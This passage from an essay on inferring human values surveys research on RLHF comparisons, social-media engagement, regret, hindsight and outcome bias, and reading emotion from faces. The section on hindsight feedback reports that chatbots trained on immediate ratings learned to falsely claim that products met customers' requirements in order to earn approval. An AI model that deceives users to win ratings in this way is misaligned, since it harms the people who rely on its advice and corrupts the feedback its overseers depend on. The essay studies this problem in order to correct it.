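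An English-speaking doctor has heard thousands of people use the same words as her patient. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) concedes that he had stated his problem too individualistically by considering Karl, the person being interpreted, apart from others of his kind. What the words mean is therefore usually the least doubtful step in inferring what people value from what they say. "Want" and "happy" are exceptions, because people who share a language still use them for different things.

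### Wanting, choosing and being happier

Many surveys ask people how happy they are, and some economists treat the answers as a measure of what people value. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) tested this assumption in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* They described two options and asked people which they would choose and which would give them a happier or more satisfying life. In one scenario, one job paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and the other paid $140,000 and left time for six.

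People usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. The exceptions followed consistent patterns. For example, people gave money more weight when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Among options they expected to make them equally happy, they tended to prefer the one that offered a greater sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status.

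Because both answers were hypothetical, the same economists next studied a real decision with large consequences. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014) reports a survey of 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training posts to the national system that assigns them. The students also said how happy they expected to be in each post and how it compared on features such as prestige. Their rankings implied substantially different trade-offs between these features than their predictions of happiness did. Answers about life satisfaction matched the rankings more closely than answers about feeling happy.

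A student may rank a prestigious hospital first even though she expects to be happier elsewhere. She may care only about happiness and be choosing badly, or she may also care about something else. The data fit both explanations. If the second is right, her ranking may be sensible, and asking her only about happiness would miss part of what she values.

### Asking which answers to trust

If some answers are unreliable, an observer might ask people which ones. *Normative assumptions* considers this idea, extending an earlier essay in the same series that had considered trusting people's statements of regret to the other things people say about their values. One could collect many such statements, add people's statements about them, and let a machine learn which to discount.

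The labels have the same problem because they also come from people, as noted in the earlier discussion of labelled lies. Someone who says "I am not racist" can add "and I was telling the truth just now", but the second claim is no more reliable than the first. Using other people as judges doesn't remove the problem, since the machine then corrects some people's biases according to the biases of others.

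A lie detector can still be useful where somebody can check the facts. A researcher could ask smokers whether they had smoked that day, test their breath, and train a program to tell the honest answers from the dishonest ones. To use the program on "I want to stop", she would have to assume that people lie about their values the same way they lie about smoking. Even a perfect lie detector would test only sincerity, so it would pass smokers who wrongly believe that they want to stop.

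Armstrong does not dismiss the procedure, but he thinks that using the machine's output as the *definition* of human values would probably fail horribly in unusual cases. His alternative starts with emotions and personal stories. He defends it on the grounds that people are better at drawing some distinctions than others, so it matters which questions a machine's designers ask first. That seems right, but his essay includes no experiment showing that his order of questions works better.

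### Comparisons as training data

Companies that build AI systems collect stated preferences on a large scale by asking people to compare pairs of outputs for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. The question of which poem is better has no correct answer, so developers use people's choices instead.

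The usual model of how people compare is the Boltzmann rule, which, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, researchers have extended from actions to direct comparisons. For two outputs A and B with scores U(A) and U(B), it becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

Here β, which stood for a discount rate in the first section, measures how reliably a person picks the output she values more. If A scores one point more than B, she picks A 50 per cent of the time when β = 0, 73 per cent when β = 1 and 99 per cent when β = 5. Developers assume that β is positive, but clicks can't confirm this. The sign flip applies to clicks too, because reversing the signs of both β and the scores leaves every probability unchanged.

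Some departures from the rule are not random. Lambert mentions that people's preferences shift as they label one example after another, although the algorithm treats each click as independent, and that how the options are displayed on screen affects which one people choose. Labellers may also have their own aims. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed that a machine would learn from them. They sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm, which was public-spirited but meant that their answers did not disclose what they thought.

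The earlier example of the delivery robot showed that people can prefer one clip to another for different reasons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider three quantities that a person might compare when watching clips of a delivery vehicle:

- **Partial return** is the total reward collected during the clip.
- **Regret** is how much the vehicle's decisions in the clip fell short of the best ones available.
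- **Change in expected return** is how much better or worse off the vehicle ended up than it could have expected at the start. Without chance events, it ranks clips exactly as regret does.

In the game, the vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose it starts six moves from the goal. In clip A, it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the goal and picks up no coins. Clip A has the higher partial return, −1 against −3. But after clip A the vehicle is nine moves from the goal and can finish with at most 40 points, while after clip B it can still finish with 44, the most possible from the start. The regret is therefore 4 for clip A and 0 for clip B.

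With β = 1, someone who compares partial returns prefers clip A 88 per cent of the time, while someone with the same reward who compares regrets prefers it 2 per cent of the time. An algorithm that wrongly assumes people compare partial returns might infer from their choice of clip B that they dislike coins.

Most researchers assume that people's preferences follow partial return, although earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that regret describes them better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's preferences fit a chosen model. They taught every participant the points system, so the researchers knew which reward participants were supposed to apply. They then compared ordinary participants with others they had nudged towards one of the models. Some saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate it and were then tested in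 the same game or a new one. The last groups only answered a different question, either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", instead of "Which path do you prefer?"

| Change | Target model | Participants (changed / ordinary) | Did choices move towards the model? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen | partial return | 39 / 42 | yes | yes |
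| Quantity on screen | regret | 43 / 42 | yes | yes |
| Training, same game | partial return | 10 / 10 | yes | no, it got worse |
| Training, same game | regret | 10 / 10 | yes | yes |
| Training, new game | partial return | 10 / 10 | yes | yes |
| Training, new game | regret | 10 / 10 | no | yes |
| New question | partial return | 9 / 9 | slightly | yes |
| New question | regret | 9 / 9 | not significantly | yes |

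To judge the learned rewards, the researchers checked how often a machine pursuing them played nearly as well as possible. Showing people the answer worked, but designers can't do this outside an experiment because they don't yet know the reward. Training worked when people stayed in the same game. In the new game, the preferences of people trained to calculate regret did not move closer to the model, perhaps because the calculations had tired them out.

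Changing the question is easy, but the effects were small and sometimes unintended. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to compare changes in expected return, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

Most groups had only nine or ten people, so these results are suggestive at best. The experiments do show that the link between reward and reported preferences can change while the reward is held as constant as possible. But the participants were applying a points system they had just learned. If a designer trained labellers to answer differently about their own values, he could not check whether the training had changed their preferences or only how they expressed them. The distinction between these models matters less for chatbots at present, because labellers mostly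 compare single responses rather than long sequences of actions.

### What people click on and what they say they want to see

Social media companies have evidence of both what users say they want and how they behave, and they mostly use behaviour. They rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, replies, reposts and time spent looking. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well this ranking matches what users say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, with the two lists mixed together.

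The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the tweets normally vary), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower than the recent political tweets, by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm chooses what they see.

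Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), asked 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that went against a user's stated values were more likely to appear in the algorithm's feed than posts that agreed with them. Michael Bernstein, the paper's senior author, explains in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that people engage with some posts because they agree with them and with others because they are angry, but platforms treat both as a desire for more.

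An angry reply is a good example of a signal interpreted with the wrong model, but that doesn't show that the survey answers are right. Milli and colleagues interpret the answers as people's more reflective preferences, and engagement as partly a product of automatic biases. A sceptic could say that people enjoy a fight and are embarrassed to admit it in a survey. Both accounts are consistent with the gap between survey answers and engagement, and with the extra time people spend on the platform.

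Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and built a new list from the ten highest-scoring tweets. This list contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because users had rated down tweets from the other political side and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a larger pool might have included civil opponents whom users would be glad to read.

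In another version, the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by favouring those without hostility towards political opponents. This greatly reduced the hostility users saw without showing them more of their own side. But the researchers chose this rule without users asking for it.

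## Regret and other judgements made afterwards

At fifty, with a cough that will not clear, the smoker tells her doctor, "I wish I had stopped at thirty." If she is right, she wanted good health more than she wanted cigarettes, and she smoked for twenty years by mistake. A plain "I want to stop" would have told the doctor about the want but not about the mistake. Regret therefore looks like just the signal an observer needs, since it seems to reveal part of a person's reward and a fault in her planner at once. (Regret here means the ordinary feeling and not the technical measure.)

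People can regret an outcome without regretting the decision that led to it. Suppose a man takes the train to work and a signal failure delays him for two hours. He says "I wish I had driven" because he disliked the delay, but he doesn't think he chose badly and will take the train again tomorrow. A listener learns something about his reward but nothing about his planner. If he had heard about the signal failure on the morning news and taken the train out of habit, he could have said the same thing and meant that his decision was wrong. Only regret about a decision is evidence of an error, and a person's words often don't show which kind of regret they mean.

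### A sword or an iPhone

Armstrong's essay on regret, part of the *Normative assumptions* series, works out what an observer gains by trusting what people say about their regrets. A man has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a sword as a gift, and otherwise he receives an iPhone. He then says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". His policy is to say that he is happy after getting the sword and unhappy after getting the iPhone. Four constants, any of which may be negative, describe his reward:

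- **α** is how much more he values getting the sword than getting the iPhone.
- **β** is how much more he values saying "happy" than saying "unhappy", whichever gift he got. (It is only a weight here, and has nothing to do with discounting or reliability.)
- **γ** is the extra value of saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" if he got the sword.
- **δ** is the same extra value if he got the iPhone.

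The last three treat his words purely as speech acts, with no built-in meaning. He may say "happy" because it is true, because it is polite, or because he likes how it sounds.

Armstrong considers only two planners, the fully rational p and the fully anti-rational −p. After getting the sword, the man gains β + γ by saying "happy" instead of "unhappy", so a rational man says "happy" only if β + γ ≥ 0. After getting the iPhone, he would gain β + δ by saying "happy", so a rational man says "unhappy" only if β + δ ≤ 0. Together these give γ ≥ −β ≥ δ. An anti-rational man chooses the lower-scoring answer, so the inequalities reverse to γ ≤ −β ≤ δ.

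Neither condition mentions α. The man did not choose his gift, so until the observer assumes something about what his words mean, his policy is consistent with wanting either one. Setting β to zero and the other constants to 1 or −1 gives four explanations:

| Planner | α | γ | δ | What the man is like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | −1 | wants the sword, means to tell the truth, and does |
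| p | −1 | 1 | −1 | wants the iPhone, means to lie, and does |
| −p | 1 | −1 | 1 | wants the sword, means to lie, and fails |
| −p | −1 | −1 | 1 | wants the iPhone, means to tell the truth, and fails |

Suppose we add the normative assumption that people's expressions of regret are true. The man says he is happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone, so α ≥ 0, which rules out both rows in which he wants the iPhone. The observer now knows what the man wants, but not whether he is rational. He may be honest about wanting a sword, or he may be trying to hide it and failing every time.

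To learn more about the planner, the observer can let the man influence which gift he gets, for instance by dropping hints. If he hints for the sword and later says he is happy with it, p explains both actions. If he hints for the iPhone and later says he is happy with the sword, −p explains both. Mixed planners, such as one that is rational about hinting and anti-rational about speaking, are also possible, but they take longer to describe. Simplicity barely helped to choose between a pair and its sign flip, but here the regret assumption has already fixed the sign of the reward, so simplicity can help identify the planner. If the observer repeats the experiment with coats, books and holidays, and the man always hints for the things he later says he is happy with, the simplest remaining explanation is that he is rational.

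This works only if the man's statements are always true, which depends on the context. He may be thanking a beloved but formal grandmother for the iPhone. Suppose that in three cases out of ten he says he is unhappy with what he hinted for. He may have hinted for the wrong thing three times, or he may have hinted correctly every time and been joking when he complained. An observer who allows exceptions to the regret assumption can attribute fewer errors to the man by discounting more of his statements. Simplicity then no longer clearly favours either explanation, and the observer must again try to separate complicated biases from real values.

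Armstrong still thinks the assumption helps if stated regret is often correct, but he says that making full use of it would require a much better understanding of how regret works. He suggests, among other things, asking people which regrets are genuine, but this has the same difficulties as asking them which of their answers to trust. A reader of the essay imagines someone with "hyperregret disorder" who regrets every choice, so her regret is no evidence of her preferences. The reader also recommends looking at what psychologists already know about regret.

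### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died, although the students knew the odds in both cases. Seven of the eight students who were asked whether the outcome should count said that it should not, but it still affected their ratings.

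Twenty students is a small sample, but the effect has held up well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. A successful outcome raised ratings of the decision by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and by 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not matter.

An outcome that never happened can also affect how people judge a decision. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chose $200 over an 80 per cent chance of $300, then found out how the gamble would have gone. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

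Judging a decision by its outcome is often sensible. If an observer doesn't know what the physician knew, the patient's death is some evidence that the physician ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey removed this reason by giving participants all the relevant information. But they asked about strangers' decisions, so their result applies to regret only if people judge themselves in much the same way. If they do, someone whose good decision turned out badly will sincerely report a mistake she did not make. The bias can also keep people from regretting bad decisions, as when a drunk driver gets home safely.

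Knowing an outcome also makes it seem more predictable, an effect called hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) gave students a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who were not told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while those who were told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. Falsely telling students that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for that outcome from 21 to 38 per cent. Across several such stories, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

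Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, but they still overestimated what they would have known. So a doctor may not be able to correct the smoker's regret by asking her to forget about her cough. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failed ones.

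Together, the two biases can turn regret about an outcome into regret about a decision. The man on the train first wishes the signal hadn't failed. By evening, he may feel that the line was always unreliable and that he ought to have driven.

### Things done and things left undone

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people which of two hypothetical investors would feel greater regret. Paul and George both own shares in company A, and both would be $1,200 richer if they owned shares in company B instead. Paul considered switching to B and decided against it, while George owned B and switched to A. Ninety-two per cent of people chose George. An observer who measured loss by the strength of regret would conclude that George cared more about the same sum of money.

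Over a lifetime, the pattern seems to reverse. In *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (1994), Gilovich and Medvec asked 77 people about the biggest regrets of their lives. Excluding regrets about events beyond anyone's control, 63 per cent were about things people had failed to do. Eleven people regretted not pursuing an interest, but nobody regretted time spent on a hobby, even one they had since given up. Gilovich and Medvec also asked 32 people to compare their most regrettable action with their most regrettable failure to act. When considering the past week, 53 per cent regretted the action more, but 84 per cent regretted the failure to act more when considering their whole lives.

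The size of this shift is uncertain. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* describes a 2022 replication that supported three of the original studies, though with weaker effects. The replication did not support the comparison of regrets from the past week with regrets from a whole life. According to the news site Silicon Canals, the 2,600 participants in Richardson and Gilovich's *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (2023) showed the shift over time, but failures to act did not clearly dominate their lifetime regrets. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, by Towers and colleagues, found that only 54 per cent of people's greatest regrets were about failures to act.

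One of Gilovich and Medvec's explanations is that people often fail to act because they are afraid or doubtful, and these feelings fade. With a colleague, they had asked students and graduates of Cornell University how much an extra demanding course would have affected their grades, sleep and social lives. Graduates who had left about three and a half years earlier estimated less harm than current students did. This matters for inferring values from regret, because a graduate who regrets not taking the course may be right that he was too timid, or he may be mistaken because he has forgotten how tired he was.

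The strength of different regrets is also hard to compare because they involve different kinds of feeling. Kahneman suspected that people's long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and not very troubling. Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman worked together to settle their disagreement, and found in *Varieties of regret* that regrets about actions mainly involve "hot" emotions such as anger. Measuring only hot emotions would miss much of what people regret about their lives.

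Regret can increase even when the person made no mistake. In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues had 48 people play a game in which they chose one of 36 blocks, hoping to find an emerald. On some rounds, players first had to pick out a few blocks to consider more carefully. This didn't affect their chances, but after losing they reported about 7 points more regret on a 100-point scale than on rounds without this step. The more blocks they had picked out, the less they regretted the loss. The rounds differed in which alternatives players had been thinking about, but their preference for emeralds presumably stayed the same, and they could have chosen better only by luck.

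### What people remember of an experience

People also judge experiences afterwards, and these judgements can conflict with what they reported at the time. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, published by Kahneman and three colleagues in 1993, describes an experiment in which 32 men held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose by one degree. The extra half-minute was still unpleasant, but when the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 men chose the longer one.

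The usual explanation is the peak-end rule, according to which people's memories of an experience depend mostly on its most intense moment and its last moments, and very little on its length. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found the same pattern in 154 patients who rated their pain during a colonoscopy. The patients' later ratings of the total pain correlated with their pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes, and long procedures did not leave especially bad memories.

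Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) then tested the rule in a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant (4.4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.9 for the others).

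An observer who knows the peak-end rule can partly correct for it. If a patient says that a procedure was not too bad, the observer should ask how it ended before concluding that there was little pain. But the observer still can't tell from the rule whether the men who chose more cold water made a mistake. They may have wanted less pain and misremembered how much there was, or they may have cared how the experience ended, as people do with a holiday or a novel, and got what they wanted. Anyone who settles the question by treating moment-by-moment experience as the true measure of value is adding a normative assumption.

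### When avoiding regret is itself a want

So far, regret has been a signal of a reward that exists independently of it. In 1982, David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed that people also choose so as to avoid regret. In their account, called regret theory, the value of an outcome depends on what the person would have got by choosing differently. If v(x) is the ordinary value of getting x, and y is what the other option would have produced, the total value of getting x is

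v(x) + g(v(x) − v(y))

The function g is negative when x is worse than y, to represent regret, and positive when x is better, to represent what the theorists call rejoicing. It can give one large regret more weight than several small ones of the same total size.

Suppose a woman can choose between a safe prize worth 20 points to her and a ticket that has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 100 points and is otherwise worth 10. The ticket is worth 19 points on average. Suppose also that she feels no rejoicing, and that when she gets less than the other option would have given her, regret takes away points equal to the square of the shortfall divided by 100. If she takes the safe prize and then learns that the ticket would have won, the shortfall is 80 points and regret takes away 64. If she won't find out what the ticket would have been worth, she has nothing in particular to regret.

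| Her choice | Average value of the prize | Average cost of regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prize, and she will learn what the ticket would have paid | 20 | 6.4 | 13.6 |
| Safe prize, and she will never learn | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Ticket | 19 | 0.9 | 18.1 |

She chooses the ticket if she will learn the result either way, and the safe prize if she won't. An observer who didn't count regret as part of her reward would think she had changed her mind for no reason, and might call one of the choices an error. But if regret theory is right about her, both choices serve her well.

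This complicates the use of regret as evidence. If the woman takes the safe prize, hears that the ticket would have won and feels terrible, her regret shows that she likes large prizes, but it also makes her worse off than if the organisers had said nothing. Armstrong warns that an observer who relies too heavily on regret may create a "regret-minimiser", a machine that could help the woman choose well but could also stop her from finding out what she had missed.

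### When the person's values have changed

Thirty years ago, a man turned down a job with a good pension so that he could play in a band. He now has a family and wishes he had taken the job. If he always valued security more than music, he made a mistake. But he may have valued music more at the time, in which case his regret reflects the values he has now and doesn't necessarily mean that he chose badly by the values he had then.

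A smoker who regrets her habit at fifty may have cared more at thirty about evenings with friends and cigarettes than about her later health. Her regret doesn't show whether she has recognised a mistake or changed her priorities. Towers and colleagues found that 57 per cent of people's greatest regrets involved decisions that went against their own rules for living. Such regrets are good evidence of error only if people already held those rules when they broke them.

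A decision can shape the values by which a person later judges it. A young man who leaves his band for a job might come to care about pensions and be glad he left, but if he stayed, he might come to care even more about music and be glad of that. He would have no regrets either way, so his lack of regret wouldn't show which life better suited him as he was when he chose. An observer who calls a decision an error because the person regrets it after their values have changed is assuming that the later values have authority over the earlier ones.

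### Hindsight as training data

Developers of language models have begun to use judgements made afterwards. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person rates a chatbot's advice right after reading it, before finding out whether it was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this teaches chatbots to raise people's expectations instead of helping them. Suppose a customer asks for a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A chatbot that claims to have found one gets a good rating because the customer has not yet discovered that the claim is false.

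The researchers describe the problem as a difference between two averages. An immediate rating reflects how well the customer expects things to turn out, given her beliefs after the conversation, which the chatbot can influence. A hindsight rating reflects how well they actually turn out. Waiting for real customers to live with their purchases would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers had a language model simulate the outcome before the evaluator gave a rating. The simulation can be wrong, but if its input excludes the conversation, the chatbot can't bias it with misleading statements.

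During training, a large language model, rather than a person, played the customer, talked to the chatbot, decided whether to buy one of three products, and compared two chatbots' service. With immediate feedback, it compared them right after the conversation, while with hindsight feedback it first learned something about how its purchase had worked out. Satisfaction rose during training with both kinds of feedback, but the customers' actual results improved with hindsight feedback and got worse with immediate feedback. Results were similar for chatbots that recommended restaurants and university courses.

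They then tested the shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about the products, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service, and those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

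| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| "True utility" (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings hardly differed, so on their own they would not have shown the harm. The hindsight ratings agreed much better with the researchers' measure of true utility. That measure was −1 if the product failed to meet the requirement and 0 if the participant bought nothing. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the participant paid.

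This is strong evidence that people can judge advice better once they know whether it was true. It is weaker evidence that hindsight reveals what people value, because the researchers told participants what to want. They then told buyers whether they had got it, which made up most of the utility score. Participants judged their purchases within a single session, so their values had little time to change. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not discover that they had passed up a good product. The experiment could therefore detect regret about buying, but not the regret about missed opportunities that people often report when they look back on their lives.

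Chance played little part in the shopping task, because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. With investments or medical treatment, an evaluator who sees only one outcome may reward a chatbot for being lucky. Outcome bias would do little harm if the simulation sampled many outcomes and each rating rose in proportion to the outcome's value to the person, because good and bad luck would average out. But if people feel one large regret more keenly than many small ones, as regret theory allows, chatbots trained on their ratings may learn to give advice that nobody will regret much instead of advice that serves people best.

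For a chatbot that advises smokers, the simulation would have to cover decades rather than minutes. It could show an evaluator a smoker at fifty with a cough, but someone would first have to decide what she will care about at that age, and whether to judge the advice she got at thirty by her values at fifty.

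## Facial expressions and other displays of emotion

People often react to things before anyone asks what they think of them. A guest who tastes his tea may smile or wince within a second, before he can compose a polite answer or find reasons to regret his choice. But several steps separate his values from his facial expression.

### From a reward to a smile

Suppose a manager tells a woman that the company is moving her team to Leeds, and she smiles. The interpretation model is again a chain:

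event → what she believes about it → how it compares with what she wants → what she feels → what she shows to the people present

When a person compares an outcome with what she wants, psychologists call the comparison an appraisal. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) describes the theory that people evaluate an outcome on a few dimensions that matter to them, such as whether it helps their goals and whether they expected it, and that their emotions arise from this evaluation. How she shows the emotion depends on her audience and on custom, so she might smile for her manager and scowl when she tells her sister.

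If the observer doesn't know what the woman believes or whom she is trying to please, her smile fits opposite rewards:

| Does she want to move? | What she believes | Her audience | Why she smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | the manager is serious | nobody she needs to please | she is pleased |
| no | the manager is joking | nobody she needs to please | she is amused |
| no | the alternative was losing her job | nobody she needs to please | she is relieved |
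| no | the manager is serious | the manager, who decides promotions | she is being polite |

The relieved woman would rather stay where she is, and smiles only because she had expected something worse. Ong and his colleagues found that people judge how a gambler feels by both the amount won and how it compares with the gamble's average payout. Their participants thought that falling short of the average would affect a gambler more than exceeding it by the same amount, and that narrowly missing a bigger prize would make the result feel worse. If real gamblers feel this way, a woman who wins $50 after expecting $100 may look glum although she likes money. A program that used her expression to score the $50 would wrongly count it as something she didn't want.

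Knowing how someone appraised an event helps predict their emotion, but even a detailed description of the appraisal doesn't determine it. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which a program received ratings of 25 features of people's appraisals for 6,000 real-life events. From a list of 14 emotions, it picked the one the person had reported in 51 per cent of cases, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing.

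### Working back from a face

Cognitive scientists have studied how people reason backwards along this chain. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, built a model of an ideal observer who sees what someone did, how things turned out, and the person's face before (F₀) and after (F₁) she learned the outcome. The model gives each combination of belief and desire a probability:

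P(belief, desire | action, outcome, F₀, F₁) ∝ P(F₁ | belief, desire, action, outcome) × P(F₀ | belief, desire, action) × P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how plausible the combination of belief and desire was before the observer saw anything. The other terms are how likely someone with them would be to act as she did, to look as she did beforehand, and to look as she did afterwards. The two terms for faces make up an interpretation model, and the term for the action is a planner.

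In the researchers' main story, Grace hears that a plane has crashed on a route that her colleague John often flies. She wants John either to live or to die, and believes either that he was on that plane or that he took a safe one. Suppose she looks unhappy while she waits for news, then looks happy on hearing that John is alive. Grace has done nothing, so the action term drops out. With invented probabilities, and all four combinations equally plausible at the start, the calculation runs as follows:

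| Grace wants John to | She thinks he was on | Unhappy before | Happy after | Result from the second face alone | Result from both faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| live | the crashed plane | 0.8 | 0.9 | 45% | 72% |
| live | a safe plane | 0.2 | 0.9 | 45% | 18% |
| die | the crashed plane | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
| die | a safe plane | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5% | 8% |

Grace's second facial expression alone makes it 90 per cent likely that she wants John to live, but gives no evidence about which plane she thought he was on. Her two expressions together make it likely that she feared he had crashed.

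People reason in much the same way. Wu and colleagues asked some online participants to estimate the terms in the formula, such as how plausible a given expression would be if Grace wanted John to live. Others saw the faces and judged what Grace believed and wanted. When 52 people saw only her reaction to the outcome, they generally identified her desire but not her belief. When 57 people saw both reactions, they identified the right combination in all eight versions of the story. The model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.95 in both experiments, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers removed faces from the model, the correlations across all their experiments fell to between 0.09 and 0.53.

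Children learn early to infer what people think and want from their emotional reactions. At 18 months, but not at 14 months, they can tell from a person's reactions that she likes a food they dislike. Wu, Baker and colleagues, in *Children’s ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions*, found that children of about six could infer both a belief and a desire from whether someone's expression changed between expecting an outcome and seeing it.

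The sign flip also applies to reading facial expressions. If Grace's expressions meant the opposite, the same two faces would make it 90 per cent likely that she wanted John dead, but the observer would be just as confident as before that she thought he was on the crashed plane.

### When the action makes no sense

In another pair of experiments, Grace visits a chemical factory and puts white powder into John's coffee, believing it to be either sugar or poison. The model's action term now matters. The model assumes that people usually act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true, so if Grace wants John to live, she should add the powder only if she thinks it is sugar.

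This assumption helped participants when it was correct. They could identify both Grace's belief and her desire from a single expression, which they had mostly failed to do in the plane story. But it misled them when Grace acted against her own wishes. In one version, she wants John to live, believes the powder is poison and puts it in his coffee anyway, as someone might do at gunpoint. John survives, and Grace looks happy and surprised. Participants correctly inferred that she wanted him to live, but decided she had thought the powder was sugar. Seeing her face beforehand as well helped them find the right answer in only one of the four versions in which her action made no sense. The model made similar mistakes, and its answers correlated with participants' answers at 0.985 when they saw one expression and 0.95 when they saw two.

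Wu and colleagues call the assumption of rational action a "double-edged sword" and say it could mislead in cases such as addiction and compulsion. For example, if the smoker wants to stop and looks miserable as she lights up, an observer who assumes she is acting rationally may conclude that she doesn't know cigarettes are bad for her, when in fact she is acting against what she wants.

The high correlations do not show that people read faces correctly, because the researchers made Grace's expressions by blending photographs according to their own theory. They used positive faces when she got what she wanted and added surprise when she had been wrong. The "right" answer was the combination they had used to choose the face. A further test used films of a professional actor who had been told Grace's beliefs and desires, and the correlation was still 0.91. But the actor was showing how he thought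 such a person would look, and the researchers did not record anyone whose colleague might really have died.

Houlihan and colleagues studied how people predict emotions from events without seeing a face. They used a British game show in which two contestants secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, he takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Their model first infers from a player's choice how much he cares about money, fairness and his reputation, assuming that he is approximately rational and follows the Boltzmann rule. It then compares the result with what he wanted, what he expected and what might have happened instead, and uses these comparisons to predict 20 emotions.

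Predictions based on money alone did not match those of human observers, who also considered the players' social preferences when predicting nearly every emotion. This suggests how a facial expression could add to the evidence from a choice. A contestant who takes the whole pot and looks ashamed probably cares about something besides the money. But here too the researchers compared the model with observers' predictions, and they say they did not test whether either was right about the players' real emotions.

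### Do faces show what people feel?

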